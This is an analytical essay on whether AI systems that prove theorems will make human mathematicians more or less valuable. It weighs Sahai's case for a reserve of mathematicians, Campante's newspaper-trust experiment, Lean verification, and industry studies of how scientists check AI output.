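Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, published *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog on 24 September. He remembers undergraduates who could understand new mathematics, but much more slowly than the top students. Almost all of these slower students gave up on doing research. He expects every mathematician to learn how they felt, because AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and work much faster than people.

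He thinks mathematicians should stay anyway. He imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one extraordinary set of ideas from an AI system, with AI helping them understand it. His main reason is human agency, by which he means people should be able to consider alternatives and decide what kind of world to build.

His example is a fusion power plant that an AI system has designed using principles nobody had thought of. It would produce one terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, and robots are ready to build it. Before approving it, people would want to know how to contain a failure and what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down.

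The system might also supply a proof that the plant is safe. Sahai is willing to leave such proofs to machines, but he points out that "a theorem can only exist within a model", meaning a mathematical description of the plant. A proof might show that the walls never melt if they conduct heat at a certain rate. If radiation damage lowers that rate after five years, the walls may melt even though the proof is still valid. Somebody has to compare the description with the experiments, which is harder than comparing a Lean statement with a textbook definition because nobody has a complete description of a real wall.

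Sahai considers the reply that AI could make this comparison too and then decide whether to build the plant. He calls that a serious position and concedes that involving people does not automatically improve a technical decision. But he objects that enormous decisions would then rest on reasons no group of people understands. This may not persuade someone who cares only about whether the plant is safe, and Sahai doesn't claim to have shown that people would make it safer.

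Sahai wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically skilled people whom society can call on, but even someone who shares his values can ask who will pay for it, including in years when it isn't needed. If a tenth of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release each deserve a year of study by a group of four, at $100,000 per person, the bill would be about $15 million, as much as the Simons Foundation's whole effort. The companies could easily afford that for one release. If a similar release came every month, studying them would cost about $180 million a year, and nobody has offered anything close to that.

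Someone would probably pay experts to understand the fusion plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, reviews a reactor's safety before anyone may operate it, and bills the applicant for its staff's time. Laws that require such reviews create paid work for experts whether or not the applicant values their understanding. But no regulator needs to approve the disproof of ETH, because its algorithms are far too slow to use in anything dangerous. The safety argument therefore applies to much less of mathematics than Sahai's title suggests.

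He also answers the objection that AI will make each expert so effective that a few will be enough. He says people need time to understand something deeply, however good their tools are. That limits how much one person can do, but the number of people needed also depends on how easily they can share what they learn. Sharing was very easy for ETH, since a handful of researchers wrote the simpler proofs and everyone else can now read an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

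Mathematicians could make it easier to persuade funders by changing what they reward. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants them to give original explanations the kind of academic credit they have given new proofs. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he worries that outsiders will otherwise think proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete. He is probably right that rewards matter here, because it is hard to ask taxpayers to fund mathematical understanding when hiring committees judge candidates mostly by the theorems they have proved.

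Another guest on Tao's blog was more optimistic about work in general. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, concludes that every industry will have more jobs than people to do them. If so, mathematicians will find work, but Sahai's research groups will have to compete with every other employer to hire them.

Tao is also hopeful. In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) criticised the present emphasis on having AI solve open problems and described a future in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community. In November he told an audience at Harvard that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. Like Sahai, he describes a future worth working for but does not predict that universities will pay for it.

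### Campante's experiment with newspaper readers

Two days after the ETH release, the economist Filipe Campante of Johns Hopkins University argued in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026) that AI is very good at producing material that looks expert, whether or not it is correct. As it becomes harder to tell what is true, he argued, people should value trustworthy sources more.

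He and three colleagues had tested this on readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a major German newspaper. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), the trial's public registration, gives its planned dates as 22 February to 22 April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned readers to one of two picture quizzes. The treatment group judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The control group saw only real pictures and identified where they were from, with no mention of AI. Because both groups took a quiz, any difference between them should come from the quiz's subject.

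Campante, Durante and colleagues report in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that the AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1. If the answers follow a bell curve, that fall in trust leaves a typical reader less trusting than 54% of the control group. Readers also lost some trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself.

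Yet they used the newspaper more. Daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately after the quiz. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher than in the control group, which means about a third fewer subscribers had left. These figures imply that about 22 of every 1,000 subscribers left after the AI quiz, compared with about 33 in the control group.

Campante explains this with a mathematical model of a person who wants to know whether something is true. The value of a source is the difference it makes to how often that person is right, so a source can become less reliable and more valuable at the same time. Some invented figures illustrate this:

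| | Right alone | Right with an expert | What the expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are easy to judge | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| AI makes them harder to judge | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| AI makes them hard even for experts | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

In the second row, the reader alone does no better than chance. The expert makes more mistakes than in the first row but adds over three times as much. The argument fails in the third row because the expert does little better than the reader.

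Campante's example may be close to the third row. He notes that Tao found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof hard to understand, and asks what hope that leaves for everyone else. But if even Tao struggles with the proof, it is less clear how much he can help others understand it. The disproof of ETH fits the second row better, since specialists could explain it within days.

The experiment is good evidence about newspapers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed at the start, and the researchers measured what readers did as well as what they said. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for Süddeutsche Zeitung, which has an interest in finding that AI makes newspapers more valuable. But it is hard to see how this could have affected who cancelled.

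The newspaper result is weaker evidence about mathematicians, because the readers turned to a famous newspaper they already knew, and a new one might have gained nothing. In mathematics, the extra demand might go to someone like Tao, whom people already trust, and do little for a recent graduate. A newspaper also sells the same article to all its readers. Similarly, a million people can use one respected mathematician's published verdict on a proof, so a verdict can be worth a great deal without creating many jobs.

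### What Lean takes away from the argument

The biggest gap in Campante's argument is that he never mentions Lean. OpenAI had verified its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, yet he writes that OpenAI only "claims" to have a proof and that mathematics depends on other people being able to verify it. Someone who knows nothing about fluids can check the proof by running the file through several independent kernels. If that lets her judge correctly whether the proof is right 99.9% of the time, an expert can improve her accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

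By Campante's measure, Lean makes experts nearly worthless for deciding whether a proof is correct, once somebody has checked the formal statement. His experiment is consistent with this. It suggests that people want a trustworthy source when they are unsure, but the source does not have to be a person.

Campante considers a similar objection, that people may not need to understand why something works as long as it does. He replies that someone still has to test whether it works, as in drug trials, so expertise shifts towards testing. This is a good reply for medicine, where a trial needs doctors, patients and often years, but a poor one for proofs, because a computer tests them. His argument is therefore less convincing for the field in his title than for almost any other science.

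Experts can still help with questions that Lean can't settle. A company that read in October that ETH was false might have wondered whether its encryption was still safe. Lean could verify that a subexponential algorithm exists, but not whether it threatened the company's keys, and someone could have written a confident article arguing either way. A manager with no background in the subject might have been right half the time. A cryptographer would almost certainly have known that the algorithm is far too slow to matter, which would have raised the chance of a correct answer by nearly 50 percentage points.

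The manager could also have asked a good AI model, which would probably have given the right answer. If she would be right 95% of the time by trusting the model, a cryptographer could improve that by at most five percentage points. The cryptographer's value then depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in the other 5% of cases. It would be worth paying a cryptographer to remove even a small risk to a bank's encryption, but not for most questions people ask.

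### How much checking do scientists do?

Surveys and usage records show how much work AI leaves for experts in other sciences, but AI companies have run the largest recent studies. The first, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), is a Google and Google DeepMind project with the research group MIT FutureTech. Fifteen of its 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. The researchers analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain.

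The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and said that they mostly put this time back into research. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so an employer could instead have had about five scientists do the work of six. The scientists' choice to do more research suggests that they still had useful work to do. But they were deciding how to spend their own time, and an employer deciding how many people to hire might choose differently.

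About 41% of respondents also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown with AI, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents reported spending substantial time verifying AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article about the study, that AI helps less in the laboratory.

AI could make some experts more valuable by speeding up other parts of the work. Suppose a biologist spends 20 hours a week on reading, writing and code, and another 20 on experiments. If AI makes the first kind of work four times as fast, it takes her five hours, and experiments become 80% of her 25-hour week. Anyone who can speed up experiments is now worth more to her. But her laboratory may mainly need more equipment or robots, in which case the money will go to those.

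A backlog of untested hypotheses in biology is weak evidence that mathematicians will have more to do, because mathematical proofs don't need laboratory tests. The next step after finishing a proof is checking it, and Lean already does most of that.

OpenAI's study comes closer to measuring how experts check AI's work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT through the company's programme for researchers. All three authors are affiliated with OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. To protect privacy, a program sorted the messages by task, and the researchers did not read them.

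On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests they are most involved where their knowledge matters most, though it could also mean ChatGPT makes more mistakes on difficult requests.

The figure of a third is a poor measure of how carefully scientists check ChatGPT's answers. A scientist can check its code by running it, without sending another message, and one who asks for a clearer explanation counts as following up even if she then believes whatever it tells her. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese report on the study, 许 (2026) adds that about 45% of the 251 participants who also answered a survey said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value.

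Scientists are also handing some of the checking to AI. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the participants used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. If reviewers do this routinely, more demand for checking may not mean more work for people.

Both studies depend partly on people's own estimates of their productivity. The scientists in OpenAI's survey thought AI made them nearly twice as fast, but they had all signed up for a free AI programme. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Nearly all respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that they were answering a question about an imaginary discovery ten years away,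 so the result doesn't show that AI has sped anything up.

Neither study measures what experts are worth, which would require comparing how often experts, beginners and other AI models catch the same mistakes. Neither study tracks hiring or pay. Both show that experts still spend a lot of time on AI's output, but this doesn't show that experts will stay valuable, because people also spend a lot of time on work that a better tool will soon make unnecessary.

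### Can researchers move on to more ambitious questions?

Ryan Williams, one of the three examiners of the ETH disproof, thinks experts can respond to AI by changing what they work on. In the interview that Сизов retells, he said AI is making people somewhat more ambitious. If AI can now easily do everything he used to work on, he asks himself how he can set a higher standard for the questions he poses.

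In September, for example, a researcher working on 3-SAT might have tried to improve the best known running time slightly. Now she could ask a much better question: whether any subexponential algorithm can be fast enough to use.

But models may keep turning one year's ambitious questions into the next year's routine ones, and each time fewer people will be able to find something harder. Williams is one of the leading researchers in his field, and his advice is less useful to someone who was already working at the limit of her ability.

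Models may also start choosing the questions. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a summary of a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which lists identifying promising questions and providing key ideas among the tasks that will still require human expertise. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful, since models provided them for the unit distance proof and the ETH disproof. The claim about identifying questions is more plausible, but scientists have begun to share that work with models too.

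OpenAI's study found that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) gives a breakdown of the messages about ideas:

| What the scientist asked ChatGPT to do | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | about 35% |
| Improve an idea the scientist already had | about 36% |
| Propose a research question | about 23% |
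| Something else | about 6% |

So people supplied the question or the idea about three times as often as they asked for one. Liao and his co-authors found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still exploring, but usually bring their own idea once they are working on a specific question. Scientists who ask for suggestions may not follow them, and Liao told Nature that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

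The suggestions may not be very adventurous. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by 许, sees a risk that scientists who get their ideas from AI will all work on the same popular topics. Google's survey also found a tendency towards safer questions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses, including some that models had proposed after reading the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses than others, but no type of model proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect does not exist) without being prompted.

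This last weakness may matter less in mathematics. In both May and October, models disproved claims that most experts believed, although people had posed the questions.

Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told the Washington Post that scientists have to work out which directions are fruitful. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, for example, and the question has an answer, but it probably isn't interesting. The newspaper added that AI had not yet mastered picking fruitful directions.

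AI might be slower to learn to choose good research questions because their value is hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proving a theorem in Lean is about as verifiable as a task can be, since a model can make a thousand attempts and learn within minutes which ones worked. But computer scientists needed years, and hundreds of papers, to find out how useful a question ETH was.

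If the three are right, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how it will do in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. It also means that proving theorems was one of the kinds of expert work most exposed to AI, while choosing and explaining theorems is better protected. The gap between quickly checked tasks and open-ended ones can grow even while AI gets better at both, and a mathematician's job depends on how good AI is at her work, regardless of what it can do elsewhere.

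People can also make an open-ended task easier to verify, as the physicists did when they wrote formal tests for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Experts do very valuable work when they write such tests, but afterwards a model can do more of the job without the experts.

A company may not even need a model with good taste in questions. When answers cost as little to produce as those in OpenAI's October release, a company can try every question it can find and look for the interesting answers afterwards. Taste then matters when researchers decide which of several hundred papers to spend a month on. They are unlikely to leave that choice entirely to a model, since their own time is at stake, but a field needs far fewer people to make it than it once needed to find the proofs.
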